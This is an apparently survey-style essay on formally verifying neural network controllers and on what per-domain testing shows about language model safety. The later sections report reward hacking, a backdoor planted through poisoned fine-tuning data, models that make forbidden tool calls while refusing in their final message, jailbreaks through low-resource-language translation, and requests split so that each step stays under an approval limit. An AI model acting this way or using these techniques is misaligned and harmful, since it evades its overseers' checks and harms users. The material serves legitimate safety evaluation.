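### A set that no step leaves

One kind of property does carry over from single decisions to unlimited time. An invariant is a set of states that no step of the system leaves. A system stays safe forever if it has an invariant such that

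- every starting state lies in the set;
- no state in the set is an accident;
- from every state in the set, each decision leads to a state in the set, without an accident on the way.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the set, and if it is there after n steps, it is there after n + 1.

The third condition is pointwise because it concerns one state and one decision at a time. The covering theorem therefore applies, and we can divide the invariant into cells and verify them separately, even if different networks control the system in different cells. If all the networks keep the system in the same invariant, it doesn't matter how the system switches between them. If each network has its own invariant, the state must also lie in network j's invariant whenever the system switches from network i to network j.

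Irfan and colleagues' method can compute an invariant. When both aircraft start at the same altitude, the set of reachable cells eventually stops growing, so no further step leaves it, and none of its cells contains a collision.

For simpler systems, an invariant can come from a little physics. Suppose a car is closing in on the car in front at v metres per second, the distance is d metres, and the brakes can reduce v by 5 metres per second every second. "The cars have not collided" is not an invariant. At v = 20 the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing in, so at 30 metres a collision is already unavoidable. The set of states with

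d > v² / 10

is an invariant if the controller brakes in time. During full braking, d and v² / 10 fall at the same rate, so the inequality remains true.

If the controller decides every half second, it may keep its speed only when the inequality will still hold half a second later:

d − v / 2 > v² / 10.

At v = 20, that means more than 50 metres. Between 40 and 50 metres it must brake. The specification for a single decision is therefore to brake in every state with d > v² / 10 unless the second inequality holds. A controller that only brakes or keeps its speed, and meets this specification, will never hit the car in front, however long the trip.

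### VerSAILLE and Mosaic

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general four-step method called VerSAILLE.

1. An engineer describes which actions are permitted in which states. This description is called a control envelope.
2. The engineer proves in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, that any controller within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof also covers the moments between decisions.
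3. A program derives from the envelope a formula that a single decision must satisfy.
4. A network verifier checks that the network satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant. If it does, the network inherits the guarantee.

The formulas from step 3 usually contain terms such as v² and many combinations of "and" and "or", but most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a fixed arrangement. Mosaic, the second part of the work, handles these formulas by enclosing each curve between straight lines, dividing the input space into pieces that don't overlap, and passing each piece to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a region with apparent violations, Mosaic checks it against the exact curved formula, which is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within such a region. Mosaic needed about 19,000 cases for one aircraft network, where a simpler way of splitting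 the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

The alternative is to follow the system forwards through time, but this limits the guarantee to a fixed period, and approximation errors can grow with each step. Teuber and colleagues tried four such tools on 0.009% of the states in a cruise-control problem like the one above. One tool proved safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no result. Their own tool took about two minutes to prove safety for unlimited time in all states except a small region at very short distances, where they suggest an emergency brake as a backup.

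Before retraining, this network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues trained it for two more rounds, using the verifier's counterexamples as starting points, and this removed the unsafe actions outside that small region.

They also analysed networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. Like ACAS Xu, this system selects a network according to the previous advice. The table shows the results for intruders in level flight.

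| Previous advice | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
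| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the previous advice was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

The two safe results do not guarantee safety for long, even for part of a flight, because the system can switch to an unsafe network. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent, for example, the next decision comes from one of the unsafe networks. A guarantee for the flight needs a proof for every network the system can switch to. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advice, and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two safe networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

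The method works only if someone has already found a suitable invariant, and for aircraft Teuber and colleagues could take one from earlier research. Another approach trains a second network to find the invariant as a barrier certificate, a function whose value shows that the system cannot cross into the unsafe states. Teuber and colleagues report that nobody had scaled this approach beyond 30 units in similar settings, while their largest network had 270.

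### Most trained networks fail the right specification

Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. In one of their examples, a network trained to steer an airship around obstacles in changing winds flew 30,000 steps in tests without a crash. The verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random winds almost never produce.

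In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a successor to this work, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found the same problem with a car that follows another on a single lane, where the car in front can brake or accelerate at any time. They proved a control envelope safe for trips of any length, even if reaction time and braking power vary within limits. They then trained two networks in a common driving simulator and checked them against the envelope, and both failed. The verifier's counterexamples led to 538 crashes in the default simulator for the first network and 4,852 for the second, which was meant to be an improvement. These figures count counterexamples, so they don't show which network would crash more often in traffic.

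The proof for the envelope also did not fit the networks that came with the case study. The written specification has an action called "brake" that always slows a moving car. In the simulator, the action lowers a target speed by 5, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore speeds up when it "brakes", because its new target is 15. A proof about the written specification would not have applied to that car, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with direct control of the brakes.

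In VerSAILLE, a proof assistant checks the envelope but a separate program checks the network, so a bug in that program could produce a false guarantee. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, describes a trusted chain of evidence from the automatic verifier to the proof assistant as a central challenge for verified network controllers.

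## What do separate tests per domain or task say about the whole?

Separate tests per domain give an upper bound on the whole model's failure rate, provided that the tests are random samples of real requests and we know what share of requests falls in each domain. They give a much weaker bound for the worst domain, and none for a domain that nobody tested. For a general-purpose assistant, such tests are often the best evidence available, because its domains lack the exact boundaries and specifications that a proof needs.

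### The average and the worst cell

Let pᵢ be the share of all requests that fall in cell i, and θᵢ the share of those requests on which the model fails. If every request belongs to exactly one cell, the total failure rate is

F = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ.

The earlier calculation for misrouted medical requests was a case of this formula with two cells. F can be low even when one cell fails much more often than the others. If 19 of 20 equally used cells never fail and the last one fails 1% of the time, F is 0.05%. F matters most to a company counting failures across all its users, but the failure rate of the worst cell matters more to people who work mainly in that cell. It also matters more to everyone if usage shifts toward that cell or somebody deliberately picks requests that fall in it.

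Suppose we draw 300 random requests from each of 20 equally used cells, and the model passes all 6,000 tests. If the model fails in cell i at rate θᵢ, it passes that cell's 300 tests with probability (1 − θᵢ)³⁰⁰. The chance of a clean result across all cells is the product of these probabilities. For a given average failure rate F, the product is largest when the model fails equally often in every cell, so it is at most (1 − F)⁶⁰⁰⁰. At F = 0.05%, that is just under 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 0.05%, in the sense that a model with a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

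Now suppose we want a separate limit for each cell and 95% confidence that all 20 limits are right. Each limit can then have at most a 5% / 20 = 0.25% chance of being wrong. A cell with a failure rate of 1.98% has a 0.25% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the limit that holds for all cells at once is about 2%, or 40 times the limit on the average.

A single limit on the worst cell can be tighter. If any cell failed more than 1% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so the chance of all 20 cells doing so would also be below 5%. This gives a limit of 1%, but only because every cell passed all its tests. If every cell failed 1.2% of the time, there would be a 42% chance that at least one passed all its tests, and anyone who then reported "below 1%" for that cell would be wrong.

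When usage changes, the limit on the average rises by at most the largest factor by which any cell's share grew. If the share of the cell that grew by the largest factor went from 5% to 50%, for example, the limit rises at most tenfold.

| Usage after the tests | Limit on total failure rate |
|---|---|
| Every cell has 5% of requests | 0.05% |
| One cell has 20%, the others share the rest equally | 0.2% |
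| One cell has 50%, the others share the rest equally | 0.5% |
| One cell has all requests | 1% |

These limits depend on random draws within each cell, and 300 rewordings of the same ten questions are not 300 independent tests. The limits also depend on the grader detecting failures. If it misses half of them, the limit on the average doubles to 0.1%. An attacker searches for failing requests instead of drawing at random, and needs to find only one of those that remain in a cell with a failure rate of 0.01%.

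The usage shares are also hard to know. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, point out that nobody has usage figures for a new product, that usage can change a lot over a product's life, and that users' habits differ. All three problems apply to an assistant that people can ask anything.

### When dividing the tests helps

Software engineers have long argued about whether to divide tests by cell, which they call partition testing, or to draw them at random from all inputs. If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

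1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

With nᵢ tests in cell i, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ.

If a model's inputs are divided into 50 equally used cells, and one cell always fails while the others never do, running one test per cell is certain to find a failure. Fifty random tests find one only 64% of the time, because they may all miss the bad cell. But if only 5% of the inputs in the bad cell fail, one test per cell finds a failure 5% of the time and random tests 4.9% of the time. The advantage almost disappears because the inputs in that cell no longer all behave the same way, so one test can't represent them all.

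Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, noted that perfectly uniform cells would make one test per cell as good as a proof. But knowing that the cells are uniform requires already knowing where the program fails. Showing that they are uniform is itself a proof of correctness, and the tests add nothing to it.

Dividing tests badly between cells can make them less likely to find a failure than random testing. Suppose 90% of inputs fall in cell A, where the model fails 1% of the time, and the rest fall in cell B, where it never fails. If we run 10 tests in A and 90 in B, we have a 10% chance of finding a failure. With 100 random tests, we would have a 60% chance.

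*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) works out conditions under which dividing the inputs helps. It shows that divided tests are never worse than random ones if the cells have equal size and get equally many tests. Chen and colleagues extend this to unequal cells, where the number of tests must be proportional to the size of the cell. No other allocation guarantees, for every program, that divided tests are at least as good as random ones. Proportional allocation does so for the same reason that we arrived at the 0.05% limit. For a given average failure rate, proportional tests are most likely to find no failures when all cells fail equally often, and in that case they do exactly as well as random tests.

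A test plan that gives the best limit on the average failure rate may give a poor limit for the worst cell. Suppose one of our 20 cells gets 90% of the requests. A plan that allocates tests in proportion to requests gives that cell 5,400 of the 6,000 tests and keeps the limit on the average at 0.05%. But each of the other cells gets only about 32 tests, and 32 clean tests show only that a cell fails less than 9% of the time.

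Hamlet and Taylor found in simulations that uniform cells mattered less than one might expect. They compared failing cells in which at least 90% of inputs failed with mixed cells in which as few as 20% could fail. Divided testing was at most 22% less effective with the mixed cells. It gained far more when a few rarely used cells had much higher failure rates than the rest, because dividing the tests then sends more of them to those cells. They therefore recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts likely to be faulty, such as code by the least experienced programmer or code with a history of failures.

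Such tests are good for finding faults but poor for estimating reliability, because they don't resemble normal use. Once the developers have fixed the faults, passing the same tests is weak evidence that the system is reliable. The same is true when a developer trains a model against a list of known attacks and then reports that the attacks no longer work.

Hamlet and Taylor also reported that one clean test in each of 100 cells gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. By their figures, it takes about 4.6 million clean random tests to be 99% confident that the program fails less than once in a million uses. They called partition testing a "divide and founder" strategy, because assurance about the whole requires even more assurance about each part. In our example, lowering the limit for the worst cell to 0.05% would take about 6,000 clean tests in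 every cell, or 120,000 in total.

Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, disputed some of the earlier negative conclusions and argued that partition testing is useful. The disagreement is mostly about finding faults, and it doesn't reduce the number of failure-free tests that a reliability claim needs.

### Questions that look alike

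*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how uniform the cells of a language model are, using very small cells. It has 136 families of four questions each. Every family has one original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. The questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A family was kept only if at least three of four people solved the original.

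Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question and estimated how often a model would get every answer right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average would get all 16 answers right in only an estimated 85.8% of families. Small differences between models were also much larger on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%).

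For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, most of the drop comes from variants of a question rather than repeated tries at the same one. The model answered 95.6% of questions correctly on a single try. If repeated tries were independent, it would get four out of four right 84% of the time, but it managed 93.8%, so a model that gets a question right once will usually get it right again. If success on one question in a family were unrelated to success on the other three, the model would master 77.4% of families. It mastered 80.5%, so success on one question was only a weak sign of success on its variants.

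Running only one test per cell will often miss a failure. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had exactly one question that the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly all six times. A tester who picks one question at random from such a family misses the problem at least three times out of four. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three questions together for 11.

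The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had answered wrongly. For the same reason, the missing 14% is not a failure rate in normal use. The tests also measure ability, not safety. But the weak link between variants is a reason not to treat similar requests as one case, and it suggests testing many different requests before repeating any.

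### Safety training that covers only some tasks

A model can also be safe in every domain its developers test but unsafe in one they left out. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other situations. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this training reduced misbehaviour to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests on agent tasks.

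Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. They then asked the model pairs of general questions, identical except that one mentioned the sea, and repeated each question 100 times.

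The model never gave a harmful or hostile answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but it did 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. It never gave such an answer to a question about making quick money, but it did 4.3% of the time when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The model did as well as before on a standard test of truthfulness.

Another experiment mixed insecure code with harmless chat. Even when the insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave bad answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, telling the model to format its answer as code raised the rate to 22.3%.

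Training on harmless chat after the faulty code worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the usual questions. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were bad, compared with none from the untouched model.

These experiments show why a list of domains can be incomplete without anyone noticing. A tester who didn't know what was in the training data would be unlikely to think of "leisure questions that mention fishing" as a separate cell. In the formula, that cell has a high failure rate but a small share of usage, so random tests from normal use would seldom reach it. The experiments were small and used deliberately bad data, so they don't show how common such hidden triggers are in commercial models.

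### From chat to tools

Several groups have tested whether models that refuse requests in chat also refuse them when they can act through tools, such as a program that looks up a patient's record or transfers money. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and tools with more pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that asked for protected health data.

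They tested five open models and counted only the harmful requests that each model had refused in plain chat. The following shares of these requests led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available and no pressure was added.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
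| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R had the best figure, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is also imperfect because the versions with tools named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, using seven scenarios in each of six domains. Most scenarios included a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows how often the models made no forbidden tool call under neutral instructions.

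| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 98% | 48% | 56% |
| Legal | 94% | 44% | 54% |
| Pharmaceutical | 90% | 16% | 33% |
| Financial | 80% | 26% | 33% |
| Infrastructure | 49% | 38% | 21% |
| Education | 67% | 12% | 20% |

When the six domains are weighted equally, Claude's failure rate on these requests is 20%. If half of the requests concerned infrastructure and the other domains shared the rest, it would be 33%. Testing only the employment domain would have given a rate of 2%. Infrastructure was Claude's worst domain, but GPT-5.2 did better there than in three of the others, so one model's weak domain doesn't reliably predict another's. These results don't quite support Cartagena and Teixeira's statement that the same domains were hard for all six models.

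The differences between models also reflect how often each one calls tools. A model that calls no tool can't make a forbidden call, and Claude called none in 74% of these runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. The same model could therefore look much less safe in a product that makes it use tools more often.

In some runs, a model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final messages, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude the share was 7%. Explicit safety instructions reduced the problem but left 219 such runs across the six models. The refusal counts are based only on the final message, so some of these refusals may have come after the model had seen what the tool returned, too late to protect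 a patient whose record it had opened.

Other studies also find that models behave less safely with tools, but the size of the effect varies widely. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models that handle images as well as text. Tool use raised the share of harmful requests that these models failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious model without tools, the share rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations in chat but rates as high as 85% with tools. These numbers depend so much on the tools, the instructions and the definition of a violation that I would not use them to predict an agent's results from chat results, so agents need to be tested separately.

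### Across languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. Translation raised the share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

Plain translation seems to work much less well as a jailbreak now. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared English with four low-resource languages. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, but the rates were low in all five languages and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few harmful answers, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so the low rates are evidence of progress but don't show that the models are equally safe in every language tested.

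*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by how much training text is available, and still found that safety changed sharply between the second and third tiers for all the models tested. It also used attacks beyond ordinary translation, such as mixing two languages in one prompt or writing a language in a different script, and each had its own pattern of successes. This wider range of attacks may explain why it found more than the study of plain translation did.

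One proposed explanation for the failures is that models learn safety mainly in English, and that prompts in other languages don't activate what they learned. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in such languages are only weakly connected to the patterns inside models that go with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so the weak connections may not cause the failures.

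Testing domains and languages separately can leave most combinations of the two untested. Suppose a developer tests 20 domains in English and one of them, everyday questions, in all 18 languages. That covers 37 of the 360 combinations and misses 323, such as legal questions in Swahili. At 300 tests per combination, covering all 360 would take 108,000 tests, or 432,000 if each request were written in four different ways.

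Test results can also go out of date in cells of the partition that nobody meant to change. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless text in a single language and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. For the small model Gemma-3-1B, training in any of the languages except Irish sharply increased compliance, often doubling it, both in English and in the training language. The effect differed in other models. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one market should therefore repeat the safety tests for the others.

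### Acceptable answers that add up to harm

So far we have asked how often a single answer fails. Sometimes every answer is acceptable and the harm lies in the combination.

Suppose a company's assistant may give out salary totals for groups but never one person's salary. Someone asks for the total of a ten-person team and gets €500,000. They then ask for the total of the nine members other than Anna and get €455,000. The rule allows both answers, but together they reveal that Anna earns €45,000. Or suppose an agent needs approval for payments above €1,000. It could still send €10,800 to the same account without approval by making twelve payments of €900.

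Testing more single requests finds nothing wrong because every step meets its specification, as with the controller that ordered a turn every second and still let the aircraft collide. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this limit of checking one tool call at a time, and cite an experiment in which attackers combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences with a success rate of over 90%.

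For payments, the system can simply keep a running total for each account and check it before every payment, which turns the rule back into one about a single step. Dangerous knowledge can't be totalled this way, because it is hard to say how much each answer contributes to a harmful project, especially when most people who ask the same questions have ordinary reasons. A person can also spread the questions over several conversations, accounts or companies' models, so that nobody sees them together.

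Ordinary failures add up over the steps of a task too, as they do over the tokens of an answer. If each step fails 0.05% of the time, a 100-step task can fail up to 5% of the time, or more often if the agent's actions lead it into situations that no tester sampled.

When the harm can lie in the combination, testers therefore need to sample and judge whole conversations or tasks. The formulas stay the same, but each test takes more work and counts as only one result. If 300 random conversations of 20 messages each contain no harmful outcome, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conversations end in harm. The tester has read 6,000 messages, as many as in the first example, but has only 300 independent results.

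## How can a system be built so that partial guarantees combine?

Partial guarantees combine if engineers design each component to deliver exactly what the next one needs, and add a simpler fallback for situations that no proof covers. The covering theorem combines proofs that cover different inputs of a single function. But many systems run several functions in a row, such as a camera network that feeds a controller, and combining proofs about different functions requires another rule.

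### The assume-guarantee rule

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component delivers a certain result provided its inputs meet a certain condition. Suppose component A's output always satisfies a condition G, and component B is safe for every input that satisfies G. If B gets its input from A, the chain is safe for every input to A.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the example of a car that recognises traffic lights by camera. The network's contract is to report "red" whenever the light is red. The contract for the rest of the car is to stop within three seconds whenever the network reports "red". Together, the contracts imply that the car stops within three seconds whenever the light is red. Engineers can check the rest of the car without analysing the network, and they can replace the network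 later without repeating that check, as long as the new network meets the same contract.

The two contracts must fit together. If the network provably recognises red lights from up to 50 metres away, but the car needs 80 metres to stop, both proofs can be correct and the car can still run a red light.

True contracts may not combine into a guarantee when their assumptions are circular. Suppose component A copies B's output, and B copies A's. Then A outputs 0 if B does, and B outputs 0 if A does. Both contracts are true, but both components could still output 1. The circular reasoning is valid if each component instead copies the other's output from one step earlier and both start at 0. Both then output 0 at every step, by induction. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu note that rules for circular dependencies need inductive arguments to ensure soundness.

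### When the condition only usually holds

If B's proof assumes G, the proof doesn't cover inputs that violate G, and B may do anything on those inputs. Suppose A makes one decision per second, and each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of violating G. The chance of at least one violation in an hour is then 97%. A violation may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer rules one out.

The chain still has a weaker guarantee if A sometimes violates G. If A violates G on at most 1% of inputs and B is provably safe whenever G holds, the chain is unsafe on at most 1% of inputs. If B has no proof but fails in 1% of tests on inputs that satisfy G, the limit rises to about 2%. That limit also assumes that A's real outputs resemble B's test inputs. A proof doesn't need this assumption because it covers every input that satisfies G, however often each one occurs.

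### Splitting a network by depth

Deep networks can need more memory than the verifier's graphics processor has. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the network between layers. Its tool, CoVeNN, runs an ordinary verifier on each part. The condition G between two parts is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number passed from one part to the next.

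It is hard to find a box that is large enough to contain every output of the early layers but small enough that the property can be verified for the later layers. In a worked example, the network has two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the property is that the first output exceeds the second. The early layers pass two numbers to the later ones.

1. A quick calculation shows that these numbers lie between −5 and 5 and between −10 and 10. The verifier can't prove the property for the later layers on such a large box.
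2. CoVeNN samples the early layers' behaviour and finds values only from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. This box is too small, because some inputs lead outside it.
3. It tries a box in between, from −3 to 3 and from −5 to 5. The verifier can't prove that the early layers stay inside, but its bounds show that they exceed these limits by at most 1 and 2.
4. CoVeNN widens the box by those amounts, to −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. The early layers provably stay inside this box, and the verifier proves the property for the later layers on all of it, which completes the proof.

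A box can also lose information that tightening the box cannot recover. Suppose we cut the earlier function max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, between the two ReLUs and the sum. Each ReLU's output takes every value from 0 to 1, so even the smallest possible box allows both outputs to equal 1 and the sum to reach 2. The true sum is at most 1, but no box at this cut can prove it. We can prove it by first splitting the inputs at 0, or by replacing the box with the condition that the two outputs add up to at most 1.

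Duong and colleagues tested seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Three of the networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and four were residual networks (ResNets), which classify images. The verifiers had 24 GB of graphics memory and an hour per property. The table shows how many properties they proved with the verifier NeuralSAT, on its own and inside CoVeNN.

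| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total of 140 | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

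Cutting the network was enough for many of the ResNet proofs, but the autoencoders also needed refinement. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, the total rose from 11 to 59. Duong and colleagues attribute α,β-CROWN's lower score partly to an autoencoder layer type that several of its heuristics don't support. Much of CoVeNN's advantage comes from fitting into memory, so a processor with more memory would probably reduce that advantage.

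CoVeNN can prove a property but not refute it, because a point in the box that violates the property may not correspond to any real input. It is also only as sound as the verifier it uses, NeuralSAT, which had 94 faulty results in the 2026 competition. Each of the 140 properties concerns a small neighbourhood of one image. CoVeNN combines proofs about layers, so covering the input space remains a separate task.

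### One controller per track segment

The assume-guarantee rule also works for a journey in stages, where G describes the state in which one stage ends and the next begins. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan et al., 2021) applies the rule to a simulated F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car steers by LiDAR, which uses laser beams to measure the distance to the walls. The track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90° and 120°.

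Each kind of segment has an entry set and an exit set, which contain positions, headings and speeds. Two conditions make the whole track safe:

- from every state in the entry set, the car reaches the exit set without hitting a wall;
- every state in an exit set lies in the entry set of whatever segment can come next.

If the car starts in the first segment's entry set, it gets through that segment safely and arrives in the entry set of the next. By induction, the proof covers tracks of any length, with the segments in any order. Unlike the invariants in the section on closed loops, the entry sets constrain the car only where segments meet, so it can swing wide mid-turn as long as it doesn't hit a wall.

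The entry sets are small. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the car must be between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall, pointing within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and travelling at 2.4 metres per second. A program found these sets by simulating trips and enlarging the sets until they were consistent with every trip. Ivanov and colleagues then enlarged them slightly more, to allow for approximation errors, before running the verifier.

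A separate network detects the type of segment from the LiDAR readings and chooses the controller. This detector is sometimes wrong, because the LiDAR reaches only five metres and a sharp turn can look like a straight corridor from further away. Ivanov and colleagues verify each segment with the detector and all the controllers included, so the proof also covers the moments when the wrong controller is steering. The same approach would suit a mixture-of-experts model whose router makes mistakes.

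Verifying the whole controller in this way takes a lot of computing time. The researchers cut the entry set for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took 6 to 12 hours on average, and some took more than 60. The total for the four kinds of turn is about 36,500 hours, or at least 19 days on their 80-core machine if each piece occupies one core. Only about 5% of that time is spent on the neural networks, and the rest is spent analyzing the car's motion and the different walls that each beam might hit.

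Much of the verification time is due to the boundaries between segments. The controller runs ten times a second, so the car can be up to 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller can react. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough, and verifying the four turns took about 208 hours, less than a hundredth of the time needed with the delay included.

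Dividing the task also helped with training. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks of several sizes on one whole track, and none completed a lap safely, while the controllers trained on separate turns did. However, the proofs apply to a model of the car with 21 laser beams, while the real sensor has 1,081. They also do not cover turns at angles other than those verified.

### A contract for a camera

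Camera images are harder to model than a few laser beams. TaxiNet is an experimental 24-layer network that uses a picture of an airport taxiway to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller steers by these estimates. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35° of its direction. Proving directly that it will would require a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take, in any light and weather, which nobody has.

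In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) therefore leave the network out and calculate what its estimates would have to satisfy. They model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and let the estimates take any value. A program then works backwards from the accidents and rules out every estimate that could lead to one. The remaining estimates define the weakest sufficient contract, meaning that a network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it meets the contract.

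The contract allows harmless mistakes. In the simplest version, position and heading each have three ranges, which makes nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, so only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, and the contract allows all three, although two are wrong.

No proof shows that TaxiNet meets the contract, so a monitor checks its estimates while the aircraft is moving and halts the system at the first violation. The monitor doesn't need the aircraft's true position as an input because, in the model, the starting point and the commands so far determine it exactly. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface would also affect the aircraft's motion, so the guarantee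 would depend on how accurately the model describes that motion.

The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe but may stop it often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated the chance of a violation for a more accurate and a less accurate version. That chance approaches 100% for both versions as the trip gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. With the error rates in their published model, the monitor would stop the aircraft within its first two decisions on about 8% of trips. A condition that usually holds, but not always, therefore leads to interruptions instead of accidents, which is acceptable only if stopping is safe.

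*Scenario-Based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) accepts a probability of error instead. The method divides the task into scenarios by environmental conditions and uses recorded data to summarise the network's performance in each one. A proof rule then gives an upper bound on the probability that the system fails, however the conditions vary during the trip. Watson and colleagues apply the method to an aircraft that taxis by camera and to a simulated F1Tenth car. As with separate tests per domain, the bound holds only for scenarios that the recorded data represent well.

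### Safety Nets

If a verifier fails on a few cells, a fallback can handle those cells so that the whole input space is covered. A Safety Net is such a fallback for collision avoidance. The networks imitate a lookup table, which can supply the right answer wherever a network gives the wrong one.

1. Divide the inputs into cells and check in each one whether the network gives the same advice as the table.
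2. Store the table's advice for every cell in which the check fails.
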